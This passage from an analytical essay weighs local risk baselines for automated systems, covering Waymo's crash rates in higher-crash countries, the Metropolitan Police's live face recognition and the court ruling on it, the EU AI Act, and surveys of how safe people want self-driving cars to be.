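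We can't safely assume that Waymo would keep either its percentage advantage over human drivers or its American crash rate in a country where people crash much more, because most of its crashes depend on other people. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS count, Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was the main contributor, or might have been, in only 10. That is 0.2 crashes per million miles, compared with 1.08 for the other 54.

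Suppose that in some country both human drivers and the people who run into Waymo's cars cause crashes five times as often as in the American cities. The human rate is then about 20 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's own errors become *m* times as common on the unfamiliar roads, its rate is:

*r* = 0.2 × *m* + 1.08 × 5

If the car makes no more errors than before, *r* is 5.6, or 72% below the human rate. If it makes 20 times as many, *r* is 9.4, or 54% below. It would have to make about 74 times as many errors to match the human rate. The estimate of its errors comes from only ten crashes, but the margin is wide enough that a car like Waymo's has a good chance of being safer than local drivers in many countries.

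The calculation covers crashes rather than deaths, and nobody knows *m*. A car trained on roads with kerbs, lane markings and working traffic lights might fail in ways its makers never saw at home, as Waymo's cars did at freeway closures. Passengers in a poorer country might also get a cheaper system with fewer sensors. Waymo's record is not evidence about such a car, which would be closer to the invented system Y than to X.

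A local trial could take less time than one in a rich country, because a higher human crash rate reduces the miles needed to show whether a driverless car is safer. If human drivers had 20 injury crashes per million miles, about 320,000 miles would be enough to confirm that a driverless car was 80% safer. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in just over five months.

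Measuring the human drivers is harder. Police records are poor in many of these countries, and IIHS depended on good ones. A regulator could instead put cameras and crash sensors in a group of human-driven taxis that served the same streets at the same hours. This would avoid the disputes between IIHS and Waymo over unreported crashes, road types and areas. If the two fleets were the same size, each would need to drive about twice as many miles, because the human rate would also be uncertain. Neither fleet would drive far enough to compare deaths, so the regulator would have to base its decision on injuries.

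## Police face recognition and local crime rates

Crime, like road deaths, is far more common in some places than in others, and police sometimes cite high local crime as a reason to use a tool that people elsewhere might refuse. A clear example is live face recognition, in which cameras film everyone who walks past and software compares each face with those of people the police are looking for. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used it since 2016.

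### From a face to an alert

The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how a match works. The software turns a face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every face on a *watchlist*, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a preset threshold, officers receive an alert, look at the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. The system immediately deletes the numbers for everyone else. Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is not enough reason to arrest or search anyone.

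Watchlists had an average of 15,537 names in the 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. Each name is another chance of a mistake. If *q* is the chance that one comparison gives a false match, and *W* is the number of names, then for a passer-by who is not on the list:

chance of a false alert ≈ *W* × *q*

Tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 2023 fit this rule. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged about 1 face in 60,000 when the list had 1,000 names and about 1 in 6,000 when it had 10,000.

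A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more wanted people. The Met raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.64 in July 2024. It had one false alert for every 33,435 faces between January and early September that year, and about one per 300,000 in the following twelve months. The higher threshold is probably the main reason for the drop. Missed suspects are harder to count than false alerts, because they walk past without triggering an alert. In the laboratory's tests at 0.6, the software identified 89% of the listed people who passed, and it could not have identified more at 0.64.

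### Arrests and errors

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time, about 3,100 for every arrest. After the court ruling in April 2026, the force reported more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. It also counted 12 false alerts in 2025, none of which led to an arrest.

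The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. That is hard to reconcile with London's population, which is about 13.5% Black. If false alerts occurred at random in a crowd with that share, the chance that eight or more of ten would involve Black people would be about 4 in a million. The crowd would have to be roughly half Black for that chance to reach 5%.

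Biased software is only one possible reason that Black Londoners get more wrongful stops, and the laboratory found no significant difference by race or gender at a match threshold of 0.6. The cameras may stand where more Black people live. The watchlists may also contain more Black people, which would lead to more false matches for Black passersby because software tends to confuse people who look alike. If the choice of sites or names is the cause, more accurate software would reduce the number of wrongful stops without distributing them more fairly.

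### Why the same error rate gives different results

Suppose the software catches 90% of the listed people who pass and wrongly flags 1 in 50,000 of everyone else. If *p* is the share of passers-by who are on the list (the *base rate*), *s* the share of them it catches and *f* the false alert rate, then:

share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *s* × *p*]

The table shows the result for 100,000 faces in three invented places.

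| Passers-by on the watchlist | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 2 | 69% |

The cameras wrongly flag the same number of people in all three places, but the police find more wanted people in some than in others. This difference is the best statistical argument for using the cameras only in some places.

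A trial at London railway stations came close to the bottom row. According to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, the transport police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that the first 330,000 faces produced no correct alerts. The software found nobody, but it probably made no more mistakes than it does on the streets, since the Met's recent error rate implies one or two false alerts from that many faces.

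A perfect record can be equally misleading. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex called the technology "100 percent" accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 correct alerts. Even at the Met's error rate, Sussex police would have had a better than even chance of seeing no false alerts across that many faces.

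The base rate also depends on whom the police put on the list. They can lower the share of wrong alerts by adding people they don't intend to arrest. Big Brother Watch complains in *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaking their conditions. Checking on the other 79 may have been useful, but a correct alert doesn't always lead to an arrest.

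### How the Met chooses its sites

The Met's policy allows police to deploy face recognition for three reasons: the place is a hotspot for crime or missing persons, the police are protecting a public event or important infrastructure, or they have intelligence that a particular person on the watchlist is likely to be there. Local crime rates matter only when the place is chosen as a crime hotspot.

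To find crime hotspots, analysts divide London into hexagons 400 metres across. They score each hexagon by how many crimes happened there over three years, how serious they were and on how many days they happened. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for its police area.

This threshold is relative, but unusually, it compares each hexagon only with others in the same police area. Suppose one area has four hexagons with 400, 300, 200 and 100 crimes, and another has four with 40, 30, 20 and 10. The hexagons with 400 and 40 qualify, so the cameras may be used in a hexagon with 40 crimes but not in one with 300. The Met therefore doesn't apply the principle that more dangerous places should accept more surveillance, at least not across London as a whole. If crime halved everywhere, a quarter of the hexagons would still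 qualify, whereas a country stops qualifying for mass azithromycin once its child mortality falls below WHO's cut-off.

An officer who wants to use the cameras at a hotspot must also show that the deployment is *proportionate*. This means that it is likely to achieve its aim, that no less intrusive method would do, and that its benefit justifies the interference with people's rights. A deployment is harder to justify the more people it affects. The cameras scanned 97 faces a minute at a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and 9 a minute in Thornton Heath, so a deployment that led to the same number of arrests per hour would be easier to justify in Thornton Heath.

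### The court ruling and the planned law

In February 2024, police face recognition cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to keep young people out of violence, with his brother. A court wanted the brother for breach of bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met later paid him a settlement.

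Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Met's revised policy. They argued that it left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras, a fault for which the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in 2020. Their expert estimated that 62% of London's road area lay in a crime hotspot or on a route into one. The Met calculated that the parts of hotspots where cameras could stand made up 7.6% of London. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, refused to admit the expert's evidence because the share of a city that a policy covers does not show whether the policy is clear or arbitrary. They dismissed the case on 21 April 2026.

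The ruling settles less than the Met's celebration suggests. The judges did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate or broke the police's equality duty, because the claimants did not argue either point. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also stresses how much the narrow challenge left unanswered.

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police face recognition, but the government now plans one. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), to use it in an area, police would need to believe that wanted people could be there. Independent experts would test the software for bias, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The condition about wanted people is weak if it applies to a whole watchlist. The Met's deployments in late 2024 and early 2025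 found about nine listed people each, so an officer could believe that someone on the list might be on almost any busy street in London.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan but asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality. As of 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament. The Metropolitan Police plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

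### Harms that don't share a scale

On the roads, a regulator can subtract one number of deaths from another. Face recognition may prevent assaults, but the harm it adds consists of wrongful stops and the surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong, and often falls on different people. The local rule, *r* ≤ *b*, has no meaning until somebody decides how much of one harm is worth how much of the other. If an arrest is worth *v*, a false alert costs *w* and scanning one face costs *u*, the test becomes:

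permit if *v* × arrests > *w* × false alerts + *u* × faces scanned

Leaving false alerts aside, the Met's use of face recognition is acceptable if one arrest is worth scanning more than about 3,100 people. A pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned just over 470,000 faces and led to 173 arrests, or about one arrest per 2,700 scans. Better data cannot settle whether either use is acceptable, because people disagree about whether an instantly deleted scan does any harm and whether they should be able to walk through a city without identity checks.

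In 2020 the Court of Appeal called the effect of police face recognition on a passer-by negligible, and held that the effect did not become weightier because many others experienced it too. The Met's policy does count the number of people affected, which is more sensible, because otherwise scanning all of London would be no harder to justify than scanning one street.

Arrests are also only an indirect measure of the crimes they prevent. The Home Office reports that overall crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. These figures are closer to what a regulator needs to know, but without a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused or whether some of the crime moved elsewhere.

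### Recorded crime as a baseline

Poor records in Ethiopia make road deaths look rarer than they are, and uneven policing can make crime look more common in one place than another. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 200 drug offences a year, and police discover 10% of them in the first and 30% in the second, where they patrol more. Police would record 20 offences in the first and 60 in the second. If they send face recognition cameras to the second neighbourhood because of these records, they are responding partly to their own earlier decisions about where to patrol.

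Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 how this could happen in Oakland, California. They fed the city's drug crime records into an algorithm that police forces used to predict crime. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poor and non-white neighbourhoods, where police had already made most of their arrests.

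The problem is probably smaller for the Met's hotspots. The scores give more weight to serious crimes, which victims are more likely to report, and many of the people the cameras identify are wanted for something they did elsewhere. But if officers stop someone and find a knife or drugs, the offence may count towards the hexagon's next score. The Met could reduce this effect by scoring places only on crimes that victims report.

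### The case for using it more where crime is high

People in a high-crime area stand to gain the most from each arrest, and a ban would not make their streets safer. The base-rate example supports this benefit argument, because the police there find more wanted people for the same number of mistakes.

Face recognition may also be more accurate than stop and search. About 70% of stop and searches in England and Wales lead to no further action, while about 2% of the Met's alerts were false between January and early September 2024, although the threshold was below 0.64 for most of that time. If the cameras replaced some of those searches, fewer innocent people might have to deal with the police. But the comparison overstates the cameras' advantage, because a search can lead to no further action even when the officer stopped the right person. Police also haven't promised to search fewer people,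 and officers never checked three million faces from memory, so most of the scanning adds to existing police work.

Residents may want more protection, too. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that about 80% of Londoners support the technology. But that figure covers the whole city, including quiet suburbs where people may support cameras they seldom pass. In the United States, a 2020 Gallup poll found that 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. People who want police in their area may not want face recognition, though. Thompson, who patrols streets in London to prevent youth violence, went to court against the cameras.

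### The case for the same rights everywhere

The opposing argument is that innocent people keep all their rights even if their neighbours commit more crime. If privacy in public is a right, a local majority can't give it up for everyone else, just as passengers in the invented country C can't consent for pedestrians.

The risk of a false alert also adds up for people who live near the cameras. At one false alert per 300,000 faces, a resident who passes a fixed camera 500 times a year has about a 1 in 600 chance of a false alert each year, while a visitor who passes once has almost none. This average understates the risk for people who closely resemble someone on the watchlist, because they may set off an alert every time they pass. Thompson could expect to be misidentified again for as long as his brother stayed on the list.

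Poor and ethnic minority neighbourhoods may carry more of this burden. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) describes a report in which a Green Party member argues that the technology disproportionately affects Black and brown communities. Holgate and Farbey accepted that a discriminatory policy could be unlawful, but found the claimants' argument on this point too thin to decide the case.

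People can have equal rights even if some streets have more cameras than others. A city can set rules for who may go on a watchlist, how accurate the software must be and who must authorise its use, then let police choose places where they expect to find the people they are looking for. High crime is then a good reason to choose a street, but not to loosen the conditions for the people who live there. This is the mixed rule, with conditions instead of the numerical cap.

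### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to look for a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

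Even then, the use must be strictly necessary, and police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are seeking. They must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register it in an EU database, and limit when, where and on whom they use it. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop and delete the data. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output.

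A high crime rate is not one of the purposes for which the Act permits police to use live face recognition. Local danger matters only once police have a permitted purpose, when they weigh how serious and how likely the harm would be if they did not use the system. Their country must also have passed a law allowing the use, and that law may be stricter than the Act but not looser.

The Act does not bind Britain, but the Met's hotspot deployments would probably break it if it did. Their watchlists can include people whom police suspect of ordinary theft, which is not among the Act's serious crimes, and the Met's own officers authorise each deployment. The European rules would probably have prevented many of the Met's 962 face recognition arrests in the year to September 2025, which a defender of the Met could hold against them. Losing those arrests is a consequence of refusing to let local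 crime rates widen the list of permitted purposes.

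## What surveys say about the risk people accept from machines

Crash records can show whether a driverless car is safer than local drivers, but they don't measure whether people are willing to ride in it or walk beside it. Researchers have tried to measure this willingness by studying the risks people already take and by asking people directly, with very different results.

### Starr and the risks people already take

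In a 1969 Science article, "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk the public accepts. He assumed that a society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error. For each activity, he compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit in dollars per person. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones, such as the supply of electric power. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people seemed to accept about eight times as much risk from an activity worth twice as much.

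Starr suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease. If so, they would tolerate more danger from machines in countries where disease kills more people, and a local baseline would describe what they already accept. But accident statistics show only what people put up with, and someone who rides to work on an overloaded truck may have no other way to get there.

Otway and Cohen (1975) explain in *Revealed Preferences*, their comments on Starr, that the alternative is to infer preferences from surveys. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle (2013), the psychologist Paul Slovic concluded from decades of such research that experts judge a risk by how many people it kills or makes ill, while most people's judgements are far more complex. People are less willing to accept a risk that is new, beyond their control or potentially catastrophic, and the risk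 from a driverless car can seem to be all three.

### Driverless cars in Tianjin and South Korea

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. The study randomly assigned 239 of them to questions about human-driven cars and 260 to questions about self-driving ones. Respondents rated each of a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

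The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve for each kind of car:

share who accept = *α* − *β* × ln(death rate)

Here *α* and *β* are constants estimated from the answers. Setting the share at half and solving for the death rate gives the risk that half of the respondents would accept. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans and compared the two countries. The table shows annual deaths per 100,000 people.

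| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Rate that half accept from human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Rate that half accept from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |

People in South Korea and China wanted self-driving cars to be between four and five times as safe as the human driving they called acceptable, which was itself far safer than the driving they had. Compared with actual road deaths, the self-driving cars that half of the respondents accepted were about 38 times as safe in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China. The multiple of four to five was widely reported, including in CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018). ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride* misapplies it to actual road deaths, using a world average of 17.4 per 100,000, and concludes that people would accept about three to five.

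China had more than twice South Korea's road death rate, yet the Chinese respondents accepted only about a quarter as much risk from self-driving cars. This is the opposite of what a local baseline would predict. But it is only one comparison, and neither sample was representative of its country. Respondents also had to judge death rates ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and many people struggle to tell such small numbers apart. How many times safer than human driving the cars must be also depends on how many people have to accept the risk. In South Korea, the multiple was 3.0 for the rate that 30% accepted and 8.7 for the rate that 80% accepted. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, Liu called the Tianjin result "not conclusive".

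A follow-up survey tested the multiple of four to five less directly. Young South Koreans rated their willingness to ride in a taxi from 1 to 10. They rated a human-driven taxi at about 6.1 and a self-driving taxi with the same safety record at 4.6. Another group rated a self-driving taxi that was five times as safe at 5.6, and the gap between this and the human-driven taxi's rating could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the multiple, but they tested no other multiple, so a taxi twice as safe might have been rated just as highly.

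### Drivers who think they are better than average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how safe a car ride would have to be before they would take it. Their first survey had 1,745 usable answers. Half of the respondents considered a self-driving taxi, and the others considered a human driver from a company such as Uber. They moved a slider to complete the phrase "drove X% more safely than the average human", where 0 meant as many accidents as the average driver has and 100 meant none.

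Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Kalra and Groves used a model to argue for allowing self-driving cars on the road at that level of safety. A regulator who followed their advice might save few lives at first, because most people would not ride in the cars.

The same people estimated how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Some of these estimates may be accurate, since a few dangerous drivers can cause so many crashes that most people are safer than average. In the invented country C, competent drivers cause 15 deaths per billion kilometres against an average of 25, so they could truthfully say that 40% of deaths would disappear. But a few dangerous drivers can't explain the results of a second survey, in which 896 people estimated what share of American drivers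 they were safer than. The median answer was 76%, although only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

People who rated their own driving highly also demanded a safer car, which suggests they compare it with their own driving. Someone who believes they have 66% fewer accidents than average has a reason to refuse any car with more than 34% of the average accident rate. If that belief is false, a regulator could fairly discount the demand.

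An experiment with 1,925 online workers casts doubt on the idea that people are stricter with machines because they overrate themselves. Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. The average self-rating fell from safer than 73% of drivers to safer than 61%. People also demanded less safety from human drivers, but not measurably less from self-driving cars. Overall, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

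One possible explanation is that people especially resent harm from something meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of failing, while the other had a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Many preferred the first. If the two bad outcomes are equally serious, that choice makes sense only for someone who weighs harm from the vaccine more than 100 times as heavily as harm from the disease.

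### Whether people in more danger accept more

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2022) reports results from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the foundation, a British safety charity. Of 125,911 people surveyed in 121 countries in 2021, only 27% said they would feel safe in a car without a human driver. The highest share was 45%, in Denmark. Lloyd's Register Foundation gives much lower shares for some poorer countries, including 8.4% for Indonesia and 11.2% for Zambia, but the share in Afghanistan was 44%. According to the foundation's *Nearly two thirds of people would not feel safe in self-driving cars*, people who were very worried about road crashes were less likely to feel safe in a self-driving car than those who were not worried (24% compared with 30%).

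The poll also asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In Eastern Asia, 57% expected help and 13% expected harm, compared with 22% and 51% in Eastern Africa. In Kenya, where Penda later tested its clinical tool, 57% expected harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* puts the share expecting harm at 35% in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 28% worldwide.

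Other surveys find the reverse. In an online survey of 28 countries, also from 2021, 68% of Indians trusted companies that use AI, compared with about 35% of Americans and Britons, according to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022). *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, still ranks Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI in 2025. In Voronoi's chart of 21 countries, *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?*, India, Pakistan, Brazil and China show the most trust, while 51% of Americans would not trust the cars at all.

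Part of the conflict comes from who answers. An online survey misses people without internet access, and in 2021 only 22% of people in low-income countries had been online in the past month. Worldwide, 44% of people with internet access expected AI to mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. About 29% of people in Eastern Africa and 89% in Northern and Western Europe had recently been online. If internet access were all that mattered, the shares expecting help would be:

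Eastern Africa: 0.29 × 44% + 0.71 × 28% ≈ 33%

Northern and Western Europe: 0.89 × 44% + 0.11 × 28% ≈ 42%

The actual figures were 22% and 48%, so internet access might explain about 10 of the 26 points between them. The countries also differ in wealth, with India and Malaysia much richer than Tanzania or Uganda. Trusting a company that uses AI is also different from welcoming robots that think for themselves.

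Nobody can yet say whether the 2021 pattern still holds in the poorest countries. It may never have been stable, since The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020) reports that concern in the 2019 poll was highest in Latin America and the Caribbean. The latest wave, from 2025, reached 143,459 people in 140 countries, but Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026) uses it to study everyday dangers such as traffic, crime and unsafe water. Even answers to a new AI question would need careful interpretation, because the few people in Northern and Western Europe who agree to an interview may not be typical. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) gives a median response rate of 3% there, compared with 72% in Eastern Africa.

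The evidence therefore doesn't support the assumption that people with less will accept more risk from AI, though it doesn't establish the opposite either. There is even less evidence on medicine, since none of these surveys asked people who live far from a doctor how many mistakes they would accept from a diagnostic tool.

### What a yes or a no can mean

A person who refuses a machine may expect it to be dangerous or may have a strict limit on danger. If *r*′ is the risk the person believes the machine poses and *t* is the most they would accept, they say yes when:

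*r*′ ≤ *t*

Only *t* represents the risk people accept. The Tianjin survey came close to measuring it by telling respondents the death rate. The World Risk Poll gave no rate, so a Kenyan who expects AI to do harm might accept the same level of risk as a Dane but expect AI to be more dangerous than the Dane does.

That expectation can be reasonable. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, connect distrust in poorer countries with AI that foreign companies build for other places. When Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, existing algorithms did badly because their developers had trained them on smooth American and European roads. Researchers had to label local images and train a new algorithm. Such distrust is a prediction about *r* that a local trial could test.

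Attitudes also change with events. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Lowy Institute's *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits* reports that 64% of Australians now hold that view of AI, 12 points more than in 2024. Familiarity can reduce fear. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after a ride began, and they warn that real behaviour may differ a lot from answers about imaginary cars. Most of the surveys on driverless cars were done before the public had much chance to ride in one.

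When people have few alternatives, their acceptance of a risk is hard to interpret. Patients in the invented rural clinic might accept the AI tool because fewer patients die with it than with the average clinician. If the same patients could choose between the tool and a clinician who follows the guidelines, they would probably choose the clinician. Both answers are sincere, but a survey that asks only the first question will make patients seem satisfied with a service they would exchange for a better one. Exploitation often works the same way, since a thirsty hiker in the desert will agree to an unfair price for water.

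Driving shows that people can endure far more risk than they say they accept. The actual road death rate was about 8 times the rate that half of respondents accepted from human drivers in the South Korean survey, and about 90 times in the Chinese survey. People travel anyway because they need to. This is a serious problem for Starr's method, and for anyone who defends a local baseline by saying that people there have already accepted that much risk. It doesn't affect the benefit argument, because a safer car saves lives whether or not people accepted the old risk.

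### Respecting the answers

These doubts can become an excuse for ignoring people's answers. Suppose people in country C still want Y, the cheaper driverless car, even though they know how dangerous it is and that no better one is coming. An outsider who dismisses their answer as a symptom of poverty treats them as unfit to judge their own lives. Rich people also choose from limited options, and few people discount their preferences for that reason. Surveys also reach people experts rarely consult, whereas the interview study on azithromycin included only two members of the communities concerned.

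This is a strong objection to a foreign regulator banning Y for the good of people in C, and it adds to the case for self-government, though it doesn't excuse a maker who withholds the safer X.

Refusals deserve the same respect. If a company brought a risky system to Kenya, arguing that Kenyans should welcome it because they already face a lot of danger, it would be ignoring what a majority of them told Gallup.

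But turning public caution into law can cost lives. A rule that a machine must be *k* times as safe as local people would be:

permit if *r* ≤ *b* ÷ *k*

This is still a relative threshold. With *k* at 4, it allows 1 death per billion kilometres in country A and 6.25 in country C. X, with 6 deaths, would pass in C, but with *k* at 5 it would fail, and 19 more people would die per billion kilometres. Liu and colleagues accept that such a strict policy could keep life-saving cars off the road, and they don't propose that regulators adopt their multiple immediately. Waymo's cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, measured by injury crashes, and would pass at either value.

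Passengers don't need such a rule, because anyone who wants a car five times as safe can decline to ride in a less safe one. Pedestrians can't decline the risk, so by Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks, their limit should be much stricter than the passengers'. But Shariff and colleagues' survey and the World Risk Poll covered only riding. Someone should ask pedestrians how safe the cars must be before a regulator uses a survey to decide which cars to allow on the streets.
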